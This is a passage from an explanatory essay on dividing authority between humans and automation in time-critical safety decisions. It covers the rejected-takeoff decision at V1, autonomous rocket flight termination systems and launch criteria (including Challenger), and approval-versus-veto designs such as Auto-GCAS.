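Inagaki concludes that authority over the decision should pass between the pilot and the computer according to the situation, rather than always resting with either one. Where the proof shows that the computer is always the better choice, it only continues the takeoff. Inagaki rules out an automatic stop there, arguing that no pilot would accept a computer rejecting a takeoff she was trying to continue.

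The model also supports a policy that needs no new equipment, which is for pilots to distrust the alert when they hesitate. In every row of the table, this does at least as well as trusting it. Inagaki connects this with "go-mindedness", a readiness to continue when in doubt. Airlines already teach something similar. Van Es quotes a large US operator's training material, in which the advice to pilots is to favour continuing at high speed unless they have a compelling reason to stop.

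### An invented example

A simplified calculation shows why the choice between pilot and computer depends on speed. Suppose 10 per cent of alerts are false, and the computer stops the aircraft for every alert. The pilot hesitates on 15 per cent of alerts and decides correctly on the rest. In arbitrary units, the computer's expected harm per alert is 0.1 times the harm of a needless stop, and the pilot's is 0.15 times the harm of hesitating.

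| | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of hesitating | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Close to V1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 15 |

The pilot does better at speeds well below V1, and the computer does much better close to V1. The choice depends only on the ratio of the harm from hesitating to the harm from a needless stop. With these error rates, the computer is better whenever that ratio is above two-thirds. To match the computer close to V1, the pilot would have to cut hesitation to 1 per cent of alerts.

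The 10 per cent is the share of alerts that are false, and it can be high even with a good sensor because engine failures are rare. Suppose an engine fails in this part of the roll once in 100,000 takeoffs. A sensor that gives one false alert in 900,000 takeoffs will produce nine true alerts for every false one. If it gives one false alert in 100,000 takeoffs, half its alerts will be false, and the computer's expected loss close to V1 will rise from 1 to 5.

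The loss of 100 for hesitating assumes that the pilot then stops, which is the main way that hesitating close to V1 leads to disaster. If she continues nine times out of ten after hesitating, and continuing adds almost no loss, her expected loss falls from 15 to about 1.5. That is close to the computer's 1, which is why go-mindedness helps so much in Inagaki's model. Continuing is not always so safe, however, because an aircraft that loses an engine well before V1 may lack the runway to reach the required height.

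In the example, the computer can still stop the aircraft in time. Once it is too late to stop, the computer continues the takeoff, so a false alert no longer causes a needless stop. The pilot might still try to stop too late.

### Telling the pilot "Go" or "Abort"

Part of the pilot's difficulty comes from the wording of the alert. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, so she has to combine the message with the aircraft's changing speed. Inagaki proposed a display that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead. In the model, this makes all three expected losses equal in the last phase before V1, so the computer no longer has an advantage there. When only the computer can begin to stop in time, who should decide still depends on the situation.

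Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea in 1999 on a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. They varied the phase in which the engine failed, the type of display, and who had authority. In manual mode, the pilot had full authority. In adaptive mode, the computer could take over to continue the takeoff if it determined that the pilot could not begin to stop the aircraft by V1. The "Go" and "Abort" messages helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still occurred in manual mode, while none occurred in adaptive mode.

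This supports the model, but Inagaki's later summary gives neither the number of participants nor the number of overruns, so we can't tell from it how large the benefit was. The result also follows partly from the design, because a computer that takes over and continues the takeoff whenever the pilot would be too late to stop safely prevents the kind of overrun the experiment counted. The experiment tested engine failures, for which continuing after V1 is normally right, so it could not show what would happen if a computer with the same authority continued the takeoff in an aircraft unable to fly.

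*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) also reports better results with "Go" and "Abort" messages than with an engine failure caution. It also describes a problem called time-fragility, in which an "Abort" message can be correct when it appears and wrong a second later, after the aircraft has passed V1. Inagaki and colleagues argue that this may affect both people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and they propose a display that shows that the advice is valid only for a limited time.

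Inagaki's account in the Scerbo and Mouloua volume also describes a second experiment, on a simulated heating plant. Thirty computer science students controlled temperatures and dealt with faults in the pipes. The computer issued messages to either send a repair crew to a leak or shut the plant down after a pipe break. Depending on the group, all, 90 per cent or 70 per cent of these messages were correct. In one mode, only the student could act on them. In the other, the computer could send the crew or shut the plant down itself.

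Far more accidents happened when only the students could act. Needless shutdowns became more likely as the warnings became less reliable, and Inagaki concluded from the interaction between reliability and control mode that humans should keep control to avoid such shutdowns. The students also limited water loss from small faults more efficiently, especially when warnings were reliable, while the computer was more effective when the fault was severe. These results fit the takeoff model's account of false and missed stops, in which giving the computer authority reduces one kind of error but can increase the other. However, the participants were students running a simplified plant, so the results may not apply to airline captains during takeoff.

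### Must a human always have the final authority?

Inagaki's conclusion conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, which leaves the final decision to the human. The principle is associated with Charles Billings, who wrote a 1991 NASA report on such automation in aircraft, and with the researcher David Woods. In its strongest form, it applies on every occasion, and only the human may decide when the machine takes over.

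The best reason for giving the pilot final authority is that designers cannot foresee everything. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) points out that systems need people on the spot to handle events their designers did not anticipate. A computer with the power to correct a pilot's mistakes could also overrule a pilot who has correctly noticed something it has no sensor for. It also seems unfair to take away the captain's means of changing the outcome if she must answer for it.

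The last second before V1 is a difficult case for the principle. A pilot who gets an alert too late to stop has formal authority over a choice she can no longer make well. The only thing she can do that the computer would not is begin a stop that will probably end beyond the runway. If the alert concerns only an engine and the aircraft can fly, it is hard to see what her authority protects.

Still, a defender of the principle of human authority can accept Inagaki's proof and ask for a better display. In the one phase where the computer always does at least as well as the pilot, the model gives both the same expected loss once the pilot's display reads "Go". The simulator experiment is stronger evidence against the principle, because that display did not prevent every overrun. But the experiment's published results are thin, which makes it a weak basis for a general rule. The phase in which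 only the computer can begin stopping the aircraft in time is also a problem for the principle, but who should decide there depends on error rates that somebody would have to measure.

Billings's principle is more plausible if it requires only that people set the terms of the decision in advance. Crews already accept limits on what they may decide at high speed. They calculate V1 before takeoff, the aircraft suppresses some warnings, and at Ryanair the captain takes his hand off the thrust levers after calling V1. A computer that continued the takeoff after an engine failure would apply a choice people had already made. This would not satisfy the strong form of the principle, because nobody could overrule the computer in the moment, but that form requires a human choice when there may be no time to make one.

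### When the engine is not the problem

The model's narrow scope is a more serious weakness, because a computer limited to engine failures would have authority over only the easier minority of cases. The model begins with an engine failure alert, but 82 per cent of the reasons for rejecting a takeoff in van Es's later sample did not involve the engines. The largest group, at 26 per cent, concerned the aircraft's configuration, such as wrong flap settings or a badly distributed load. Wheels and tyres accounted for another 13 per cent. Van Es notes that crews have reasonable cues and a clear rule when an engine fails, but often have to work out what is happening when the problem is something else.

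A computer with wider authority would have to determine whether the aircraft can fly. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, a guide on an aviation safety website, says that a crew should consider stopping after V1 only if they have strong reason to believe the aircraft will not fly. Large aircraft reach V1 well before the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. If the nose then will not come up, for example because of a loading error, the crew may have to stop even though they will probably overrun the runway. According to the guide, such cases account for many of the most serious overruns after rejected takeoffs.

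Pilots find this judgment hard too. Lacagnina describes a Ryanair Boeing 737 taking off from Eindhoven in the Netherlands on 4 June 2010, with a V1 of 140 knots. The crew had trouble keeping the aircraft straight, and the displays showed strange speed trends. Just after the captain called V1, the nose began to rise by itself and the aircraft moved from side to side. The first officer believed it was unsafe to fly and closed the thrust levers at 152 knots. The aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of the runway. Investigators attributed the movements to an atmospheric disturbance that they could not explain. They called rejecting a takeoff above V1 improper and unsafe in principle, but neither faulted nor approved the decision.

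When the Dutch investigators asked Boeing what "unsafe to fly" meant, Boeing replied that it describes a situation in which stopping carries significantly less risk than flying. That definition is sensible, but the pilot still has to compare the risks in a second or two. A programmer automating the decision would also have to work out how to compare them, but would have more time.

Van Es's figures allow a rough test of a computer that blocks every stop after V1, whatever the reason. Of the 72 cases from 1994 to 2008, he judged the decision to stop wrong in 32 and right in 23, and could not tell in the other 17. If continuing would have been harmless in the 32 cases but caused a crash in the 23, blocking the stops would have done more harm than good if the average crash after liftoff was more than about 2.4 times as bad as the average outcome of stopping. Some of the 23 crews may have made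 the right decision before V1 but acted too late, when continuing would have been safe. About eight of the 72 crews decided before V1, and if all eight were among the 23, the threshold rises to about 3.7, which a crash after liftoff could easily exceed. The case for an automatic "go" is therefore much stronger when the computer has determined that the only problem is an engine.

A computer would be as vulnerable to bad data as a crew. In March 2021, a Boeing 737 barely took off before the end of a runway at Lisbon. Both pilots had calculated its performance for the full length of the runway but then started from an intersection. According to SKYbrary, the aircraft would probably have overrun if they had rejected the takeoff at high speed. A computer using the same V1 could have ordered a stop with too little runway left.

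Another objection is that crews may not know who is in charge if authority changes with speed. The idea would not be entirely new to pilots, who already follow rules that change at 80 or 100 knots and again at V1. However, they call those speeds aloud, while the boundaries in Inagaki's model also depend on how quickly the particular pilot would respond. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) acknowledges that it is not obvious whether people will accept such an arrangement. Frequent shifts of control can also cause confusion, but a takeoff would need at most one. A fixed boundary announced aloud would probably be safer than a slightly better one that the crew could not predict.

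### What aircraft do now

Engineers have mostly pursued a less controversial option, which is to give pilots better information. Flight Safety Digest's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use* (1994) describes a computer display, tested on a research vehicle, that helps pilots monitor the takeoff and decide whether to stop. The NLR tested a monitor that compares the aircraft's progress with its expected performance. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, its most advanced version also predicts whether the aircraft can still stop or complete the takeoff. It can warn of slush, windshear, poor engine performance or a wrong throttle setting, so it covers some problems that Inagaki's engine alert would not detect.

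Modern airliners also automate tasks before and after the decision. Some have an automated voice that calls out V1. In the Eindhoven 737, closing the thrust levers automatically activated the brakes and the speed brakes, wing panels that help slow the aircraft. But no airliner in service appears to make the go/no-go decision, and SKYbrary's guidance still leaves it to the crew.

The magazine FLYING suggests that aircraft controlled by learned models may have to make a pilot's decisions, perhaps as soon as 2035. If such an aircraft had no pilot, nobody on board could make an exception to the rule of continuing the takeoff after V1. Its designers would have to specify in advance how it should detect that it cannot fly, a judgment that Boeing's definition still leaves to the pilot.

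## Go/no-go criteria written in advance

People who can't decide fast enough during an operation can sometimes decide before it begins, by writing down the condition for stopping and having a machine check whether it holds. A flight crew that calculates V1 before takeoff sets the condition in advance, but the pilot still has to apply the rule on the runway. When a computer applies it, nobody has to choose in the moment. The authority left to the people who wrote the rule depends on how well it fits the cases that arise.

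### What a good criterion contains

A usable go/no-go criterion specifies something that instruments can measure and ties it to a particular hazard. A computer cannot apply a general aim such as "Destroy the rocket if it becomes dangerous", and two safety officers might apply it differently. The criterion also needs to state the phase of the operation in which it applies, the threshold, the response, and a persistence time. The persistence time is how long the measurement must stay beyond the threshold before the system responds, so that one bad reading does not trigger the response.

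An invented criterion for an uncrewed rocket flying over the sea beside an inhabited coast uses the predicted impact point. This is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment.

| Part | Invented criterion |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Debris falling on the coast |
| Phase | From 20 seconds after liftoff until the impact point has passed the last coastal town |
| Measurement | Predicted impact point, calculated ten times a second from onboard navigation data |
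| Threshold | Impact point less than 5 km from the shore |
| Persistence time | 0.5 seconds |
| Response | Shut down the engines and fire the destruct charges |
| Missing data | Respond in the same way once the impact point could have reached the threshold since the last valid reading |

Someone has to justify each number in the criteria. Suppose a failing rocket's impact point can move towards the coast at 1 km a second, the rocket takes 0.3 seconds to break up after the command, and debris scatters up to 4 km. With a persistence time of 0.5 seconds, the impact point can move 0.8 km past the limit before break-up, so the limit must be at least 4.8 km offshore.

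The last row matters as much as the threshold. If valid data stops when the impact point is 35 km from the shore, the impact point will take at least 30 seconds to reach the limit. The rocket can safely fly without data for that long, an interval range safety specialists call green time.

*Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for companies that launch rockets, asks for much the same elements. Companies must define their rules before flight, with quantitative criteria, and allow for delays in hardware, software, communications and any human decision. Ending the flight must also not increase the risk to the public. A rocket that has strayed over a town may do less harm if it continues to open water, so "destroy whenever off course" would be a poor rule. The guidance also describes conditional limits, often called gates. A healthy rocket may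 cross a gate, for instance before flying over a populated landmass, but the system must end the flight if a critical measurement is out of range there.

### From an officer's console to an onboard computer

For decades, US ranges relied on officers on the ground to destroy errant rockets. *Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Ferrell, Santuro and colleagues, 2004), a conference paper on NASA's first work towards replacing this system, describes the equipment they used. Radar stations and the rocket's own transmitters supplied tracking data, which a network carried to a control centre. Officers there compared the flight with written rules. If they decided to end it, they sent a command through a ground transmitter to receivers on the rocket, which set off the charges.

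The officers therefore already worked from criteria. Automation removed the person who applied them and much of the equipment between that person and the rocket. Radio commands need a clear line of sight, so a long flight required several transmitter sites. Bull and Lanzi (2008), in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, report that powerful military radars in a neighbouring frequency band had at times made it impossible to send a destruct command to a rocket in flight, though none was needed then.

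Bull and Lanzi's paper describes the prototype that NASA engineers built to make the decision on board. It works in five steps.

1. Satellite receivers and inertial sensors measure the rocket's position and velocity. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. Satellite data corrects the drift, though interference or the rocket's exhaust can block the signal. The safety system has its own batteries and does not depend on the rocket's guidance system, which may be the thing that has failed.
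2. Several processors check the data separately. Each rejects readings that are corrupted, late or implausible, and disregards a sensor whose answer lies outside the main group.
3. Each processor compares the data with stored rules. One type of rule sets a threshold for a measurement and can detect, for example, that a stage has failed to ignite. Another draws a boundary on the map, a third sets a gate, and a fourth limits flight without valid data to the green time.
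4. If a rule for destruction applies, a timer starts counting up. The processor issues an "arm" command when the timer passes one value and a "fire" command when it passes a higher one.
5. A separate circuit compares the processors' commands by vote and passes the result to the explosives.

To handle a rocket that wavers across a limit, the timer counts up while the rocket is in violation and down while it is not, instead of returning to zero. If a rocket repeatedly spends 0.3 seconds beyond the limit and 0.1 seconds inside it, then 0.7 seconds after the first violation begins, the timer reaches the half-second persistence time in the invented criterion. A timer that reset whenever the rocket came back inside the limit would never get past 0.3 seconds.

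The voting rules depend on the phase, as Simpson explains in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a set of NASA slides on the same prototype. Before launch, all the processors must agree that the system is ready, so a single one can stop the countdown. In flight, a majority or a tie is enough to destroy the rocket. The designers thus favoured stopping in both phases, although stopping means a delay before launch and the loss of the rocket in flight.

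A tie rule has a large effect when there are few processors. Suppose each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a rocket's destruction and the same chance of failing to order it when it should, and that their errors are independent. If there are two processors and a tie counts as an order to destroy, they will wrongly destroy about 1 good rocket in 500 but miss only 1 bad one in a million. Three processors with a majority vote bring both error rates to about 3 in a million. But extra processors don't protect against a mistake in the rules if they all load the same rules.

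### Who writes and approves the rules

The range's safety staff still wrote the rules after the computer took over the decision in flight. Howard Schindzielorz, then chief engineer of the Air Force wing that ran the range at Cape Canaveral, said in 2017 that the change moved their work to before launch (Spaceflight Now, *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*). In the NASA prototype, the range safety authority and the rocket's user agree on rules for each flight, which engineers load as a human-readable file. For a commercial launch, the company must also document every limit and rule in its application for an FAA licence.

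Engineers can test the rules on simulated accidents before flight. Simpson's list includes a rocket that tumbles, one that never turns away from vertical, a fairing that does not separate, a total loss of data, and tracking sources that disagree. Ferrell and colleagues describe bench tests in which an early version of the system failed several times over 28 such scenarios, in both its decision logic and its computer's data handling. The team used those results to redesign it. An officer can rehearse too, but engineers can repeat exactly the same accident after every change to the software.

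The rules now run on shared software. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), the US Space Force had approved only one autonomous termination system by then, and several rockets used it or planned to. The system combines a common core with a software wrapper and a mission data file. Sharing the core spreads the cost of thorough testing, but an undetected error in the core could affect every rocket that uses it.

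### Tests, shadow flights and first use

The prototype's first rocket flight was on 5 April 2006, aboard a small sounding rocket launched from White Sands, New Mexico. The engineers did not connect it to any explosives. They gave one processor normal rules, which a good flight should not break. They gave the second processor three extra rules that a good flight was bound to break, by crossing a gate, passing over an imaginary protected island, and failing to ignite a third stage, since the rocket had only two. The second processor issued a destruct command for all three violations, and the first issued none.

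In March 2007, an improved version flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1, again without control of any explosives. This test was more informative because the rocket failed. Both processors issued destruct commands under a moving gate rule, which compares the rocket's progress with a line that advances over time. Bull and Lanzi count the test as a success, but NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a short report on the project's third phase, gives a more mixed account. Satellites dropping in and out of view disturbed one receiver's data, and one processor wrongly detected first-stage burnout and second-stage ignition. Someone had also set the gate to measure time from second-stage ignition instead of from launch. As a result, the two processors issued their commands at different times. In the 2006 test, one of the two satellite receivers had lost its signal at liftoff and did not recover it until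 the flight was over.

These errors did no harm because the system had no authority. The Air Force later took the same precaution with the system that now flies, running it in "shadow" mode on several launches while the older arrangement remained in charge. In this mode, the new system receives live data and reaches its own decisions, which have no effect but which engineers can compare with what happened. On 19 February 2017, when a Falcon 9 launched from Kennedy Space Center, the system became the primary means of destroying the rocket if the flight went wrong. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the range, called the launch very tense in an interview for *Termination shock*, a magazine article on flight termination (O'Callaghan, 2023). Although the computer had authority during the flight, Monteith still regarded himself as responsible, saying, "If there had been an anomaly, I was the one who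 approved it."

An ordinary shadow flight can reveal that a system would have destroyed a good rocket, but only a flight that goes wrong can reveal that it would have missed a bad one. This is the reason for the imaginary island. Even for false stops, flights alone cannot provide enough evidence. Bull and Lanzi give the required reliability as 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing this would take about 3,000 flights without a failure, and Falcon 9 had flown only 666 times by mid-July 2026. Engineers have to rely on component tests and simulations for the rest, and these cover only the faults that someone thought to include.

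US licensing rules do not require a computer to make the decision. Under the FAA guidance, a company must normally be able to end a flight if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas it does not control. Above 0.01, it needs a highly reliable system for doing so. The method can range from a pilot choosing an emergency landing site to an autonomous unit that destroys the rocket. The pressure to automate came from the ranges. After the 2017 flight, the Air Force said it expected both new and established launch companies to adopt the autonomous system as early as possible. This was partly to speed up turnaround, because the range needed several days to reconfigure its ground equipment between different types of rocket.

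### Crewed rockets, and Europe's officers

The FAA's abort rules protect the public but don't account for the people on board. An uncrewed rocket can therefore carry a system that is strongly biased towards destroying it. NASA notes that many of such a system's own unrecoverable errors will trigger destruction, so one fault may be enough. For a crewed flight, NASA requires that no single fault can destroy the vehicle. Engineers must also consider delaying destruction so that the crew can escape, other ways of ending the flight, and whether a human should be able to override the system.

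Some of these protections exist on uncrewed rockets, but only before launch. NASA (2023) gives the example of an arming switch that prevents accidental firing. The range allows the switch to be part of the ground equipment and to go out of use when the ground crews leave, so it protects those crews but would not protect astronauts.

A delay for escape also increases the risk to people on the ground. In the invented example, each second of delay lets the impact point move another kilometre, so the limit must be a kilometre further from the coast. The crew's safety can therefore conflict with the public's, and it seems right to settle this before launch instead of leaving it to an officer with a few seconds to act.

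Europe has kept people in the decision. Euronews' *Neutralisation protocol* (2026) reports that a Flight Safety Division tracks the Ariane 6 rocket in real time and can destroy it to protect people. O'Callaghan describes a January 2018 flight of its predecessor, Ariane 5. The rocket set off in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou in French Guiana, but nobody destroyed it. Both satellites reached orbit, though lower than planned. A limit on heading might have caught the error soon after liftoff. But once the rocket was close to the town, letting it continue may well have been safer, so the good outcome does not show whether the decision was sound.

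### Countdown rules

Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold for a rocket launch to proceed, such as limits on wind, tank pressures and valve positions. In the last minutes, a computer called a sequencer runs the countdown. It gives each command at its set time, checks the measurements that should follow, and stops the countdown if one is outside its limits. On Falcon 9, the last checks come after the engines ignite, while clamps still hold the rocket to the pad.

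On 20 July 2026, a Falcon 9 in California aborted its launch after all nine engines lit briefly and then shut down. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX suffers rare, last-second Falcon 9 rocket launch abort* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which confirmed only that the rocket and its satellites were safe. SpaceX did not publish a cause. The mission flew exactly 24 hours after the original launch time, according to Pearlman (2026) in *SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket sends Starlink satellites to orbit*.

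Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell whether this was a false stop. A one-day delay is consistent with either a faulty sensor or a real fault that technicians could fix overnight. Either way, the stop did SpaceX little harm, so the company could accept criteria that sometimes stop a good rocket. Aborts after ignition are also rare. The previous one for Falcon 9 was in June 2024, and that mission flew nine days later on a different first stage. Wall (2026) notes in *Twice in a row* that the July abort was SpaceX's second in a row at the last moment. The other involved the much larger Starship, and Elon Musk, the company's founder, said that at least two of its engines needed replacing.

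### Who has to prove what

With an automated launch sequencer, the burden of proof is on the decision to launch. If a required measurement is missing, the launch does not proceed, and nobody has to show that proceeding would be dangerous. The night before the Space Shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, the managers and engineers who discussed the weather reversed this burden and expected proof that launching would be dangerous.

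Forecasters expected the night before the launch to be far colder than the night before any previous Shuttle launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching with the seals below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that the launch commit criteria had no limit for seal temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

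Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe to launch, the opposite of normal practice. They could not, because seals had been damaged on a flight at 75 °F as well as on the coldest flight, and no Shuttle had flown in cold as severe as that forecast for the launch. Suppose their evidence was compatible with any chance of disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. Nobody could then prove the launch either dangerous or safe, so the decision would depend entirely on who had to provide the proof. Waiting for warmer weather would have been far less harmful than taking a 1 in 5 chance of disaster.

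Mulloy's objection had some merit. Criteria that people can rewrite at the last minute lose much of their value, because the pressure that makes improvised decisions unreliable will also affect the rewriting. That is a reason not to relax a criterion the night before a launch, but a much weaker reason not to add one, which at worst causes a delay. Mulloy treated meeting every criterion on the list as enough to launch. It is safer to treat the criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and to let a serious concern outside the list stop the countdown even if the person raising it cannot prove the danger.

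### Two flights on which a safeguard went wrong

Requiring proof of safety can also end a flight that is going well, as happened on the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, from New Zealand in May 2017. About four minutes after liftoff, at an altitude of 224 km, the safety officer lost contact with the rocket and ended the flight. According to O'Callaghan, Rocket Lab traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment. In August, the company said its own data had shown the rocket on course and performing as planned. This was a false stop, but the officer acted reasonably, because without data an officer cannot tell whether a rocket is heading for a town.

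An onboard system would probably have avoided this error because it doesn't need a link to the ground to know where the rocket is. But it can lose its own data, as the satellite receiver did in 2006, and a rule for missing data then has the same effect. Designers should use independent sensors to make such losses rare, and calculate the green time carefully so that a short gap doesn't end the flight. NASA first tested its own autonomous unit in January 2023, on another Electron.

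On SpaceX's first Starship flight, in April 2023, the destruct command took too long to work. The rocket lost control and began to tumble. SpaceX said its autonomous system issued the command and all the detonators fired as expected. The charges should have torn open the tanks and ignited the propellant almost at once, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds. Musk said the system took far too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer explosive cord. He also thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped break up the rocket. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico.

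The rule had worked, and the computer had applied it in time, but the response was too weak. The criterion's threshold depends on how quickly the response is assumed to take effect. The invented limit 5 km offshore allows 0.3 seconds for break-up. If break-up took 40 seconds and the engines kept pushing the impact point towards the shore, the impact point would be well inland before the rocket broke up. A shadow flight could not have revealed the problem, because no explosives are set off during one. The FAA made an effective destruct system one of 63 corrective actions that SpaceX had to address before the next Starship launch.

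### Can a list of criteria be good enough?

The usual objection to rules of this kind is that nobody can foresee every case. Range safety officers recognised this problem too. According to Bull and Lanzi, most ranges had a rule that let the officer end a flight for "obvious erratic flight", leaving the officer to judge what was erratic. Simpson acknowledges in slides that an autonomous system would have to emulate an officer's mind, and that there were no requirements for doing so. The team wrote rules for the Falcon 1 flight that were meant to reproduce this judgment, and one of them worked when the rocket failed. But this was only one failure, of a type the engineers had designed the rule to catch.

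A criterion does not have to anticipate every cause, however. A boundary on the map applies whether the rocket strays because of a broken engine, a software error or something nobody has thought of. Its writers only need to foresee the ways the rocket could endanger people, which are far fewer than the possible faults. This works well for flight termination because the hazard depends largely on where the debris will fall, which a computer can estimate. It works less well for the takeoff decision, where no single measurement shows that an aircraft will not fly, and there was no criterion for Challenger's seals.

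Relying on an officer's judgment instead of a written rule also has drawbacks, because the officer has only a few seconds to recognise an unforeseen case and respond to it. When a US Titan IV rocket lost control in August 1998, about 40 seconds after launch, the range destroyed it about five seconds later. That was a good response, but it left little time to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Two years earlier, a Chinese Long March rocket had veered off course at liftoff and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, and other reports suggest hundreds. The rocket carried a destruct system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of damaging valuable buildings near the launch site. If he is right, the people in charge had the authority to destroy the rocket but put buildings ahead of lives. That priority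 would have been harder to adopt if somebody had been required to defend it in a written rule beforehand.

Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who directed Kennedy Space Center, made a different case for automation in 2017. A rocket may approach the edge of its permitted corridor while its guidance is already steering it back. A human, who needs time to act, may destroy it too soon, whereas a computer can follow the correction and wait until the limit. Cabana said that such a system would be safer and more reliable than a human "if done correctly". That condition matters, as the wrongly set gate on Falcon 1 shows. An automated system applies a mistaken rule as quickly as a correct one, and there may be nobody able to catch the error.

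The two approaches can be combined. Ferrell and colleagues expected an interim period in which the onboard system would also accept commands from the ground, including a human override. An override brings back the radio link and the risk of human error, which is a drawback if it lets an officer keep a dangerous rocket flying. For an uncrewed rocket, it would be better to let an officer send a destruct command but not block one from the onboard system. She could then respond to a danger that the rules had missed, and her errors would destroy rockets unnecessarily but would not weaken the protection of people on the ground. This arrangement is much harder to defend with a crew on board, because a mistaken destruct command may kill them.

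## Approval, veto and what happens when nobody answers

Written criteria can settle when a machine should recommend an action, but designers must still decide whether a person has to approve the action first and what the machine does if that person doesn't answer.

### One recommendation, three arrangements

Suppose a rocket engine is running on a test stand while a computer monitors its vibration. When the vibration looks dangerous, the computer recommends a shutdown, and an operator has 5 seconds to respond. Under approval, the computer shuts the engine down only if she says yes. Under a veto, it shuts the engine down after 5 seconds unless she says no. It could also shut the engine down at once and tell her afterwards.

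When the operator is looking at another screen and says nothing, the engine keeps running if a shutdown needs her approval, but stops if a shutdown goes ahead unless she vetoes it. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the default action, which the designer chose, perhaps years earlier. Even a designer who never thinks about the default chooses one, because the software will do something when the time runs out.

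Suppose 80 of every 100 recommendations are right and 20 are false alarms. The operator from the earlier examples answers within 5 seconds in 85 per cent of cases and within 2.5 seconds in 36 per cent, and her answers are right 98 per cent of the time. If waiting until the deadline does no damage, 100 recommendations lead to these errors:

| | Missed stops, 5 seconds | False stops, 5 seconds | Missed stops, 2.5 seconds | False stops, 2.5 seconds |
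|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 13.4 | 0.3 | 51.8 | 0.1 |
| Veto | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 12.9 |
| Acting first | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Under approval, nearly all missed stops happen because the operator doesn't answer in time. With 5 seconds to answer, the operator misses the deadline on 12 of the 80 real faults and wrongly says no to only one or two. With 2.5 seconds, approval leaves most of the faulty engines running, while a veto comes closer to stopping the engine before the operator can respond.

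A veto differs from letting the system act first only when the operator says no in time. She prevents about 12 needless shutdowns for every necessary one she blocks, so the veto is better unless missing a necessary shutdown is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless one. This ratio is the same for both deadlines. A slower operator makes the veto less useful but no more dangerous, as long as waiting is harmless. If a damaged engine could explode within 5 seconds, the delay may be the strongest reason not to use a veto.

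The right default also depends on the action. If the computer recommended igniting the engine and the operator had only a veto, the engine could ignite while the operator was out of the room and a technician was on the stand. Silence should normally block a start and permit a stop, as in the last seconds of the Shuttle countdown. The exception is when stopping is the dangerous choice, such as during a takeoff past V1.

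Inagaki adds a level 6.5, between systems that give the human time to veto an action and systems that act before telling her. At this level, the computer tells her what it is about to do, then acts immediately. She has no time to object, but the action is less likely to surprise her.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared approval, veto and acting first in a 2001 nuclear simulation. They simulated one small part of an emergency procedure, closing off the coolant flow in a pipe. For each arrangement, they drew a network of tasks, such as commanding a valve to close and checking its state, and assigned each task to the operator or the automation. A program then ran the networks many times under different assumptions about reliability. A veto gave the shortest completion time, and acting first gave the lowest workload.

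Inagaki does not explain why a veto would be faster than acting first, which involves no waiting. Perhaps an operator who sees an action coming can prevent a mistake that would take longer to undo. No operators took part, so the result depends on the times and error rates that the researchers assumed.

In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, participants who were tired while handling several tasks were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it. This is a little evidence against arrangements in which nothing happens until a person acts. In another experiment, people did slightly worse when the automation started by itself than when it needed their approval.

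### From advice to automatic action

The collision avoidance system TCAS, which can only advise pilots, sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to identify threats. Its advice comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves at least 10 seconds for the manoeuvre if the pilots respond within the required five. If they do nothing, the aircraft continues on its path, just as a system that needs approval takes no action when nobody answers.

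The enhanced ground proximity warning system also leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots. It gives a caution about 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with terrain and a warning at about 20 to 30 seconds. A trained crew can do a lot in that time. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and the driver may never have practised responding to one. Inagaki therefore wants designers to consider both the time available and the operator's training before they choose a system that only advises.

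On combat aircraft, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) first warns the pilot to pull up. It does not intervene if the pilot does so aggressively, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the recovery. The lack of response is itself evidence that the pilot needs help, because a pilot who ignores the warning may be unconscious or may have lost track of the ground.

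The US Air Force has used the system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who passed out during a hard turn in 2016. A count of saves does not show how often the system pulls up an aircraft whose pilot was flying low on purpose. To keep these nuisance activations rare, the system has to wait until almost the last moment, when a capable pilot would already have acted. That leaves too little time to ask the pilot for approval or allow a further veto period.

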